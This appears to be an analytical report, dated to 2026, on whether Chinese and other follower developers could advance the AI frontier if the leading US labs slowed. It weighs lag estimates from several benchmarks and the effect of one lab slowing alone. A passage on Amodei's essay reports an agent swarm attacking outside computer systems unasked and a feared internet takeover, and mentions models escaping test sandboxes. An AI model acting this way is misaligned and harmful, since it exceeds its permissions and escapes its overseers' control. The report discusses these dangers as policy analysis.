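# Could anyone else carry the AI frontier forward if the leading US labs slowed down?

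## The argument that slowing down only hands over the lead

The AI frontier is the highest level of general capability that any developer has reached, and a frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. As of December 2026, three US companies work at the frontier: Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini). During 2026, many of the people who build these systems came to think that development should slow down so that methods for controlling the models could keep up. The standard objection is that somebody else, most likely in China, would carry on, so whoever slowed down would give up the lead without making the world any safer.

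### What a frontier model takes

An AI model is a computer program with an enormous number of adjustable values, called parameters. Developers train it by having it predict what comes next in text, images and code, and after each attempt the training procedure shifts the parameters a little to make the next prediction better. In a further stage, the model works on tasks with checkable results, such as programming or mathematics, and the procedure reinforces whatever led to success. Training runs on very large clusters of specialised chips, and the total number of arithmetic operations is called the model's training compute. In a May 2026 paper on competition with China, Anthropic described computing power as the most important ingredient of frontier models.

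Money pays for chips, data centers and electricity. Researchers design the training procedure and run many smaller experiments to find out which changes are worth trying at full scale. Labs also need ideas, which are harder to keep from competitors. The law professors Arbel and Tokson recount in *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (2026) that Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and that OpenAI, then a small lab, used it to overtake Google. The inputs also reinforce one another. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026), puts US computing capacity at roughly seven times China's. American labs earn more, he writes, and the revenue attracts engineers, including many from China who come partly because the chips are there.

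Every other developer is a follower, meaning its best models reach a given level only after the leaders' models do. The delay is called its lag. Meta and xAI, the AI unit of Elon Musk's SpaceX, are second-tier US developers, with vast resources but weaker models than the leaders. The best-known Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. They publish the trained parameters of many of their models, so anyone with the hardware can download and run these "open-weight" models. A follower can save work by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

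### The calls for a slower pace

In July 2026 employees of frontier AI companies issued a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 of them have signed. The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, a co-founder of Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) and Anthropic's chief executive. They worry about the automation of AI research, which the leading companies believe they may be close to achieving. Capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier", but did not yet ask anybody to slow down.

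They also conceded much of the objection in advance by describing every company and country as under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Mowshowitz writes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement and that xAI's people were conspicuously missing. He reproduces a count from the first days in which about a tenth of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. The list is therefore better evidence of what some very senior researchers think than of opinion across the companies.

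Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), went further on 12 September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must now slow the rate at which they improve their models. His first reason was that AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer. His second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems without being asked to, in an incident that involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults might be able to take over the entire internet.

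His plan has three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so they can check its promises. Anthropic immediately committed to this. Next, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law is an obstacle. Finally, the democracies try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments, especially China's. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) describes Amodei's preferred mechanism for the second step, a series of capability checkpoints. For instance, a model that can break out of common testing sandboxes would need certified safety properties before release.

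Pacing here means running frontier research below its maximum speed, while a pause means stopping all work that raises frontier capability. Daniel Eth, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compares a pause to stepping on a car's brakes and pacing to not bolting a rocket engine to the car. Amodei wants pacing but rejects a pause. In November, even as Anthropic put off training its next model, he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

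Amodei's September essay is awkward for both camps because he accepts the objection and uses it to set a limit on slowing down. He argues that democracies can slow down by as much as they lead and no more, because beyond that Chinese projects would pull ahead. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes him agreeing with Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world. He therefore also asks Washington to sell China no advanced chips or chipmaking equipment and to crack down on smuggling and distillation, since a longer lead would leave more time for safety work. By that evening, Parekh reports, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips, had come out against a slowdown two days before.

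### The objection in five premises

Bessent said on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (Center for American Progress, *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). At an event hosted by the news site Breitbart, he said that nothing else would matter if China pulled away (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). Politicians of both parties had been arguing this for more than a year. Arbel and Tokson cite Vice President Vance, who feared that a pause would leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese AI, along with the Republican senator Ted Cruz and the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer. Others directed the argument at Amodei. Leavy's *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026) argues that his checkpoints would cripple American open-weight models, in a field where China already leads.

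As a slogan this sounds like one claim. It is really five:

1. A follower is close behind the leader.
2. The follower has the chips, money and researchers to continue.
3. The follower's progress does not depend on the leader's.
4. The slowdown lasts longer than the lag.
5. The leader could not regain the lead afterwards.

If one of these assumptions is false, the objection is weaker but doesn't fail entirely. If the slowdown is shorter than the lag, the leader keeps a smaller lead. If the leader can recover, being overtaken is a temporary loss, which might be worth accepting for safer systems. And if the follower lacks chips or ideas of its own, it may reach the point where the leader stopped and then advance only slowly.

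How close the followers are is measured by test scores and release dates. In the spring, Bessent put the US lead at three to six months, according to the Miami Herald's *Scott Bessent has an urgent message for all Americans*, and in November Wang put it at six to nine. Assessing the followers' inputs means listing who controls clusters large enough to train a frontier model, how much the followers can spend, and where researchers would go if the leading labs gave them less to do.

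Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the stock of chips matters more than the measured lag. He estimates that the US has about nine times China's AI computing power, somewhat above Wang's figure, and calls this the real American advantage. As AI takes over more of the research, having more chips amounts to having more researchers and running more experiments, so a country with nine times the chips could lose a few months and stay ahead. Parrack thinks this advantage might not hold if China pooled its chips while American companies kept theirs apart, or if the export controls that maintain the ratio failed.

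How long a leader keeps its lead during a slowdown depends on how much it slows. Suppose a follower is six months behind and keeps up its speed. If the leader stops, the follower catches up in six months. If the leader drops to half the follower's speed, the gap closes by half a month every month and takes a year to disappear. In general, a lag of *L* months lasts *L*/(1 − *s*) months, where *s* is the leader's speed as a fraction of the follower's. If *s* is 1 or more, the follower never catches up. Pacing therefore need not give up the lead as a pause eventually would, because a leader whose research was about to accelerate steeply could forgo the acceleration and still move as fast as everyone behind it. Estimates of how soon a follower could pass a US frontier that had stopped altogether apply to a pause, the harder case.

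The claim that a country can't regain a lost lead in AI comes from the idea of self-improving AI. In *The AI danger that matters most?*, Thiessen (2026) argues that if the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in missiles during the Cold War, the United States could have responded by building more. But each generation of AI becomes the tool for building the next, he argues, so the country in front improves faster. He quotes Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril, as saying that once you fall behind in AI, "it's impossible for you to ever catch up".

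Arbel and Tokson doubt that small leads compound, because returns to technical effort usually diminish, electricity and factories limit progress, and a rival whose systems also begin to improve themselves would soon close the gap. If Thiessen is right that small leads do compound, the US lead ought to be compounding already, and China should be falling further behind for as long as American labs keep moving. The danger would then lie in stopping long enough for China to pass, and slowing a little would do much less harm. Earlier technologies in which followers overtook leaders are relevant here, as is whether American labs could speed up again after a slowdown.

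### Catching up and carrying forward

The remaining premise is that followers make their own progress, which could mean either of two quite different things. They could catch up to the level at which the leader stopped, or they could carry the frontier forward by producing models more capable than any that exist, with no leader to learn from.

OpenAI's o1 illustrates the difference between catching up and carrying the frontier forward. Released in September 2024, it was the company's first model to work through a problem at length before answering. Researchers had long speculated that this approach would work. OpenAI revealed little about its methods, but the release showed that the idea was sound, and four months later DeepSeek caught up with R1, a model of the same kind. If OpenAI had stopped work in the summer of 2024, DeepSeek would have had to carry the frontier forward itself, by picking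 this idea out of many candidates and committing its scarce chips to it without knowing that it would succeed. The example does not show that DeepSeek would have failed. Arbel and Tokson, who give the example, think that o1 shifted the contest towards algorithms, where Chinese labs could invent as well as follow.

*America First*, a post that appeared soon after the July statement, uses this distinction to argue for unilateral action. American officials and companies often say that Chinese models owe their progress to distilling US ones. They also often say that China would take over if the US slowed down. These claims are in tension. If Chinese progress depends on American progress, slowing the American labs would slow everybody, and no treaty would be necessary. The more Chinese labs rely on copying, the less reason there is to fear that they would take the lead.

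The post describes this as speculation, and its evidence is thin, consisting of some social media posts and one independent researcher's rough estimate of where the abilities of Moonshot's Kimi K3 model came from. The post also acknowledges that Chinese teams are very talented and have pioneered techniques that US labs now use. Distillation needs a model that outsiders can query, so US labs could limit it by holding back releases while continuing their own research at full speed. That would protect their lead, but it would not give Amodei the time he wants. The post does raise a good question about how much of a follower's progress is home-grown and how much derives from the United States.

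### Who exactly slows down

The objection also changes with the number of developers who hold back. People often run three cases together.

The objection is most plausible when only one leading lab slows, because the other two remain at about the same level, with their own chips and staff. This version doesn't depend on any assumption about China, since the concern is that Anthropic, for example, would lose ground to OpenAI and Google.

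If all three labs slow down, their nearest successors, Meta and xAI, are also American. Both can buy the same chips under the same laws and could try to hire researchers from the labs that slowed. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Leicht warns that if a single major developer defects, the world would face almost as much risk as before.

If all US developers slowed down, which would almost certainly take a law, only foreign developers would be left to carry the frontier forward, and US export controls limit the chips that Chinese developers can buy. This is the scenario Bessent has in mind.

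In each case, the useful measure is replaceability, which is how fully and how soon others would do the work a developer leaves undone. It may be high for a single lab and low for a whole country. The claim that China would fill a gap left by America therefore needs separate evidence from the claim that OpenAI would fill a gap left by Anthropic.

### Ability and willingness

Bessent's version depends on a claim about what China wants, and the evidence for it is mixed. Stan reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026) that China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay further proof that the US was seeking technological hegemony. Singer attributes the refusal to the current rivalry and thinks it could soften once Chinese companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models. By November, Bessent was preparing talks with Beijing on testing advanced models,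 and the two governments had agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) expects China to refuse any deal that would fix it in second place.

The same reasoning appears in China. Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher whose blog post Zhang translates in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026), mourns the skills AI is about to take from him but keeps working because other companies' models "would develop all the same" if he stopped.

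Followers may or may not want to keep racing if the leading US labs slow down. This report is about whether they could, so we assume the objection is right that they would try as hard as they can, and consider how far they would get.

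## How far behind the followers are

In mid-2026, the best Chinese models were about five months behind the best public American ones on the broadest measure available, and the best European model was well over a year behind. Other estimates of the Chinese lag, often for the same models in the same week, range from zero to eight months, mainly because people test different skills and count the months differently.

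### Looking back and looking forward

The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes two measures of a follower's lag. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. Nearly every published figure measures the backward-looking gap, because it requires only past release dates, whereas the forward-looking gap requires a forecast.

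If the leader paused, the forward-looking gap would be the relevant one, since the follower would have to reach the level at which the leader stopped. The forward and backward gaps are equal as long as both sides improve at the same steady pace, but the forward gap is longer when the leader has just made a jump. In July 2026, scaling01 put China about six months behind by comparing trend lines backward. The forward estimate for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was eleven months. That model came out in April with a score well above the American trend, and the Chinese trend line would not reach that score until March 2027. Allowing for uncertainty in the trend, the wait could be about nine to fourteen months.

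### From test results to one score

Measuring either gap requires a scale that can compare models from different years. No single test, or benchmark, works for long, because today's models get nearly everything right on the tests of 2023, and every 2023 model would have failed the tests that separate today's best models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, therefore combines dozens of benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

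The method comes from the statistics of school exams. Each model has a capability *C*. Each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, which expresses how sharply the benchmark separates models of similar capability. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

so a model whose capability equals the difficulty gets half the marks. Epoch fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, looking for the values that best reproduce the scores models actually got. Two models need not have taken the same tests, provided that other models link the tests they did take. Anthropic uses a version of the same method, and scaling01 gives an example from it. A set of graduate-level science questions called GPQA Diamond has a difficulty of slightly under 130 on Anthropic's scale. Claude 3 Opus has about that capability, and it answered 50.4% of the questions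 correctly.

The scale has no natural zero, so Epoch AI set it by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, from August 2025. Only differences between scores are meaningful, and converting them into months requires knowing how fast the frontier moves. Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch found that the frontier had risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models like o1 appeared in September 2024. Non-reasoning models had improved by only 6 points a year. A one-point gap now represents less than four weeks of progress, down from two months.

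### Why eight points can mean four months or seven

Epoch AI compared US and Chinese models up to December 2025 and found that every frontier model since 2023 had come from the United States, with Chinese models trailing by an average of seven months. Epoch measured the lag for each day by counting back to the last day when the best US score was no higher than the current best Chinese score, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag ranged from four to 14 months. The longest lag ran from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed it.

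In May 2026 Epoch AI made a similar comparison between open-weight and closed models. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the two comparisons largely overlap. Between 1 January and 28 May the best open models were four months behind on average, and the average gap in scores was 8 points.

Those two numbers seem inconsistent. At 14 points a year, 8 points should take about seven months. Epoch compares the gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

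Most of the discrepancy comes from Epoch's rule for deciding that a follower has caught up. The scores are estimates, so Epoch recalculates them many times from random resamples of the test results. If the open model beats an older closed model in at least 5% of the resamples, Epoch counts the open model as having caught up. The rule is generous because a model can meet it even when its estimated score is clearly lower. When Epoch required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

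The remaining month probably arises because the frontier moves in jumps. On 20 April 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which has an ECI of 151.0. The best US model at the time, GPT-5.4 Pro, was 7.6 points ahead. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap grew to 10.7 points, or about nine months of progress at the usual rate. The backward-looking lag grew by only those three days, because it depends only on when the leader first passed the follower's current score. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the first US model to score above 151.0, on 18 November 2025, five months and two days before Kimi K2.6 was released.

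To judge a pause, I would therefore trust the score gap more than the lag, because the score gap shows how far the follower still has to go. Dividing that gap by the follower's own speed gives roughly the time it would need to catch up. In July scaling01 estimated that Moonshot was gaining 13.8 points a year and Z.ai, another Chinese developer, 16.2, compared with 14.3 for OpenAI. At those speeds, a Chinese lab would need six or seven months to gain 8 points.

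### What the US government found

The most thorough evaluation outside Epoch is by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's standards institute. CAISI (2026) reported on 1 May that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the US frontier. CAISI's scoring resembles the ECI but assigns a difficulty to each task instead of each benchmark and leaves out the slope. It gave equal weight to five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

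V4 Pro scored 800 on CAISI's scale and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

DeepSeek's own results had put V4 Pro level with US models that were only two months old. The choice of tests explains the difference. On well-known public tests V4 Pro nearly kept up with GPT-5.5. It scored 90% on GPQA Diamond to GPT-5.5's 96%, and both scored 96% on one mathematics competition. On two sets of tasks that developers could not easily have trained on, it fell far behind:

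| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2, non-public set (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 79% |
| PortBench (rewriting a program in another language) | 44% | 78% |

CAISI built PortBench itself and keeps it private. It also committed to its list of tests before seeing the results, so it can't have picked the ones that made V4 Pro look bad. Epoch AI warns that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder at raising scores on the public ones. But Interconnects AI, a newsletter on open models, reports unexpectedly good results on many obscure tests, despite large deficits on a few other unfamiliar ones, including ARC-AGI-2.

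CAISI's eight-month estimate and Epoch's four-month average also differ less than they appear to. V4 Pro's ECI is 149.2, just under the 150 of GPT-5, the model CAISI matched it with. Epoch's average is lower because its catch-up rule is generous and because it tracks whichever open model is best at the time, which in late April was Kimi K2.6.

By July, CAISI's own estimate of the lag had fallen. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matched that model, released in June, with GPT-5.2 from the previous December, a lag of six months. In cybersecurity the match was Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months older than GLM-5.2. Part of the drop may come from a change in the tests, because CAISI left out abstract reasoning, where V4 Pro had done especially badly. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, no better than V4 Pro had in the spring.

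### The dispute over Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3, by far the largest open-weight model yet, with 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot acknowledged in its announcement that K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. On 17 July Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared the American lead gone because K3 had beaten both models in front-end coding on Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Fortune (2026) quoted Arena's chief executive, who thought K3 might be the biggest release of the year. According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that China had caught up.

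K3's measured lag depends heavily on the index used. scaling01 calculated it on two general indexes and found K3 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the one from the firm Artificial Analysis, and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI. Artificial Analysis chooses the weights of its tests by hand and gives 58% of the weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, where Chinese models are strong. scaling01 thinks this makes its index a good guide to everyday usefulness but a poor one to general capability.

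The ECI calculation used a preliminary score of 155.5 for K3. Epoch has since raised the score to 157.3, but the estimated lag is unchanged because K3 still falls between GPT-5.3 Codex from early February and GPT-5.4 Pro from early March. Epoch's 90% range for the score is 154.7 to 159.7. On the US trend line, the low end corresponds to a lag of about seven months and the high end to about three, so the ECI is too imprecise to distinguish a four-month lag from a six-month one.

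The gap varies much more across individual skills. K3 matched Fable 5 at writing kernels, the low-level programs that make AI chips run efficiently, a skill useful for AI research. In advanced mathematics, it trailed the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro in early results on the FrontierMath benchmark. In Moonshot's own comparison on 35 benchmarks, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Two thirds of those benchmarks tested vision or agent tasks, and none covered cybersecurity or very long documents.

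*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint assessment by the British and American governments, found K3 clearly better than GLM-5.2 but well below the US frontier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the strongest US models reached 28.5. In 41 tasks based on real flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best US models did so in about half the tasks. At a Council on Foreign Relations event, Chris McGuire took the results to mean a lag closer to six months.

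In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz also guesses that K3 is six months behind overall, and at least four. He suspects that the benchmarks overstate K3's ability, partly because Moonshot ran them all at maximum effort, which let the model produce far more text per answer than US models do in similar tests. He also quotes the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who put K3's pretraining, the text-prediction stage, about eight months behind. The later training was closer to the frontier, in part because Moonshot had learned from the outputs of US models.

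I think the best single estimate of K3's lag is about five months, but that averages very uneven skills. The lag on long, difficult tasks matters most for the argument, because AI research consists of such tasks. Before K3, the UK's AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old US model on short cyber tasks, but only a nearly seven-month-old one on a long simulated attack.

### What percentages hide

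Some of the most quoted claims that China has caught up give the gap as a percentage. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, called the gap "effectively closed" because the top US model led the top Chinese one by only 2.7%. That figure compares Arena ratings, which work like chess ratings. The best models score around 1,500, so 2.7% is about 40 points, which means that users prefer the leader's answer roughly 56% of the time. Most requests are not hard enough to need the best model, so a model with a narrow lead in votes can still have a wide lead on difficult work.

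A percentage of a rating is almost meaningless, because the zero is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's rating, users' preferences would be the same, but the 2.7% lead would shrink to 1.6%. Percentages of ECI scores have the same problem. Kimi K3 was 5.2 points behind Fable 5, which is only 3% of Fable 5's score but more than four months of progress. GPT-5 is less than 8% behind Fable 5, which came out ten months later.

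Percentages on a fixed set of tests can still show whether the gap is widening or narrowing. According to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence analysts found that the Chinese shortfall fell from an average of 10–15% over the previous year to 9% in May and 6% in June. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%. But because test scores can't exceed 100%, the gap narrows as the leader nears that limit, even if the follower is still just as many months behind.

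### Models the public cannot test

All of these comparisons use models that are available to outsiders, and Epoch AI notes that the leading closed labs don't always release their best ones. The comparisons can therefore miss part of a lab's lead, as may have happened with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of it from 24 February 2026, according to scaling01, though perhaps not the finished one. The best public US model in Epoch's data that day scored 156.2. If the internal version was already near the 161 that scaling01 estimates for Mythos Preview, Anthropic was almost 5 points, or about four months, ahead of any public model. The public got a comparable model in April, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro.

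Chinese labs have unreleased models too, but they seem to hold them for less time. Mowshowitz says DeepSeek shipped R1 as soon as it was viable, and scaling01 estimates that more thorough safety testing in the US could add another month to the real lead. The hidden lead will vary from month to month, so nobody can correct the published lags by adding a fixed number. The hidden lead also means that a pause on research and a pause on releases would look the same from outside for a while, because the labs could keep publishing models they had already built.

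### Europe

Mistral, a French company, is the only European developer of general-purpose models with a regular place in Epoch's data. (Google DeepMind is based in London, but its models belong to Google.) Mistral has fallen steadily further behind. In July 2024, its Mistral Large 2 scored about the same as a version of GPT-4 Turbo that was three and a half months old. In May 2025, Mistral Medium 3 was roughly level with OpenAI's o1-preview, released eight months earlier. Mistral Medium 3.5, from April 2026, scores 142.5, almost exactly the same as OpenAI's o1, released sixteen months earlier.

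Mistral's Medium 3.5 was 19 points behind the best US model when it appeared. The Chinese company Alibaba had released an open-weight model with a higher score about nine months earlier, in July 2025. Epoch's data to August 2026 contain no better Mistral model, despite the "Medium" label. If the American labs stopped, European developers would catch up with them long after Chinese developers did, unless the Europeans sped up dramatically.

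### Did the lag shrink during 2026?

Epoch's published averages are a poor guide to whether China is catching up, because Epoch used different rules for what counts as catching up. Its average lag was seven months for 2023–2025 and four months for early 2026, but the change in rules means this drop doesn't show that China closed almost half the distance. Epoch's earlier comparison of open and closed models, which covered January 2023 to October 2025, gave an average lag of three months. Compared with that figure, the four-month lag is a slight increase.

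Comparing every Chinese model that set a national record with the date the US trend line passed its score gives a more consistent picture. The table does this using the scores Epoch AI published in September.

| Chinese record-holder | Release date | ECI | Points behind the best US model | Months behind the US trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 146.5 | 6.6 | 6.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 27 January 2026 | 148.2 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
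| Qwen 3.6 Plus (Alibaba) | 31 March 2026 | 149.4 | 9.2 | 8.3 |
| GLM-5.1 (Z.ai) | 7 April 2026 | 150.9 | 7.7 | 7.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | 20 April 2026 | 151.0 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Qwen3.7-Max (Alibaba) | 19 May 2026 | 153.6 | 8.2 | 6.4 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 16 July 2026 | 157.3 | 5.2 | 5.1 |

The lag stayed at roughly seven to eight months until the end of April, then fell by about two months, mostly because of Kimi K3. These dates are the most favourable for China because a new model had just come out on each, and the lag grows by a day every day until the next record. By 13 August no Chinese model had passed K3, which was then six months behind the trend. No American model had passed Fable 5 either, so the gap in points was unchanged. The best models from Meta and xAI were slightly below K3.

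The gap also narrowed in cybersecurity tests. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that the UK institute found leading open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The institute had not yet tested K3 at that point.

Four different companies set the seven records. This fits Gul's argument in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (2026). He counts dozens of Chinese developers with competitive models and points out that China would stay near the frontier even if one or two of them failed. Because the national lag tracks whichever Chinese lab has just done best, any one company is usually further behind than that lag suggests.

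There is less evidence from the autumn, and it is mixed. China Daily's 3% figure in October suggests the gap was still closing. But in November, one published estimate put the American lead at six to nine months, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a lag of up to nine months as export controls and a crackdown on distillation took effect. The narrowing between April and July is well supported, but it is unclear whether it lasted, since a single strong release from either country can move the figure by two months.

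## What happens when one lab slows alone

Chinese developers trail the US frontier by several months, but the three leading US labs are much closer to one another. If one of them slows down alone, the other two could soon do most of the work it leaves undone, so it is probably highly replaceable. Each month a lab gives up would delay the frontier by a full month if the lab were irreplaceable, but if rivals could produce the same results at the same time, the lab would only hurt itself.

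In *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, Decker (2026) argues against a pause by the leading companies. He says precautions take time and money that a company can spare only while it has a lead. If the leaders paused, he argues, the trailing companies would catch up and companies would take on riskier strategies.

### The gap to the next lab

Imagine three labs that improve at the same speed. A is at the frontier, B is two months behind and C is four months behind. If A stops for good, B reaches A's last level two months later and carries on from there. Everything A would have built arrives two months late. If B stops too, C takes over and the delay is four months.

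A short pause works differently because no other lab has time to overtake A. If A pauses for six weeks, B is still about two weeks behind when A resumes, so the frontier is late by the full six weeks. If B pauses and A doesn't, the frontier advances on schedule.

A lab that starts *g* months behind the leader and delays its own work by *d* months will reach any given level of capability *g* + *d* months after the leader would have without a slowdown. The delay to the frontier is the smallest *g* + *d* of any lab.

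| What the labs do | Delay to the frontier |
|---|---|
| A pauses for six weeks | 1.5 months |
| A stops | 2 months |
| B stops, A continues | None |
| A stops, B pauses for six weeks | 3.5 months |
| A and B stop | 4 months |

B's six-week pause adds six weeks to the delay only once A has stopped. A pause by one lab is therefore worth more when the next lab also pauses. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion in a June 2026 report on AI that builds its own successors. According to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), the company thought one lab pausing alone would accomplish much less than a joint pause, because that lab would fall behind without making the world safer.

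The real gaps are probably about as small as in the example. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's estimate that leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If he is right, one lab that stopped for good would delay the frontier by a few months at most. It might cause no delay at all, because stopping directly affects the frontier only if that lab is in the lead. Outsiders can't be sure which lab leads, because the labs have unreleased models and different labs are ahead in different skills.

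A lab can also use its lead only once. If A uses its two months now, it won't have them later, when its models may be more dangerous. The blogger Scott Alexander has a fallback plan that would save the lead for that moment. As Vitalik Buterin (2026) describes it in *Contra Scott on SURA*, the more careful companies build powerful AI as early as they can, work on making it safe, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up. Buterin objects that this amounts to racing for dominance, since in both cases people who consider themselves the good guys accelerate. In a reply quoted by Pace (2026) in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Alexander says he would prefer a pause agreed among governments and companies or, failing that, one among the most safety-minded companies.

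### Would the others keep their speed?

The calculation assumes that B and C keep improving as fast as they did before A stopped. In a long pause, any change in their pace matters more than the size of the gap. If B is 20% slower without A, the frontier is four months late after ten months, and the delay keeps growing. If B is 20% faster, the original two-month delay is gone after ten months, and from then on the frontier is further ahead than it would have been if A had never stopped.

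There are two reasons to expect B to slow down. First, it can no longer learn from A's releases which ideas work, as DeepSeek learned from OpenAI's o1. That loss is probably smaller for a lab two months behind than for a distant follower, because B already has a large research programme of its own. Second, B has one fewer competitor. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, write in the company's statement *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) that "competition drives progress". But C is only two months behind B, so most of the competitive pressure would remain. No one seems to have measured either effect.

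The other labs could also speed up by taking over A's customers, chips and staff. A dispute in early 2026 shows how quickly customers can move, although it was about how a model could be used rather than the pace of research. Anthropic refused to lift its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons for the US military. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Fudan University recounts that nine weeks later the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to put their AI on its classified networks. Anthropic expected to lose billions of dollars in revenue, but it completed a $65 billion funding round in late May.

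A lab gains little from new customers if it lacks the chips to serve them. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that in September, heavy use of the new GPT-6 Astra model left OpenAI so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro tier. A company in that position would readily rent any chips a rival gave up.

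A lab that shut down would make everything it had, including its chips and researchers, available to rivals. Much less could be available if the lab stopped only its research on more capable models, because it could use the same chips to serve customers and move its researchers to safety work.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

In November 2026, Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from that month until at least January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, will extend the delay if safety work has not progressed enough by then. He wants to use the time to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment, or how reliably it behaves as people intend.

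*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from training and running models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Dozens had already moved. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic has limited internal use of one frontier model until it does more testing, and has paused the general release of new ones.

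Anthropic's last measure is to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making future models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, describes this as an experimental first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Amodei would like the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

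Some readers doubted that the six-week training delay was a real sacrifice. Anthropic had released two new models on 9 November, and one commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company would have spent those weeks refining recently trained models anyway. But a delay of that length now means giving up more progress than it used to. ABC News reported that METR, a nonprofit that reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

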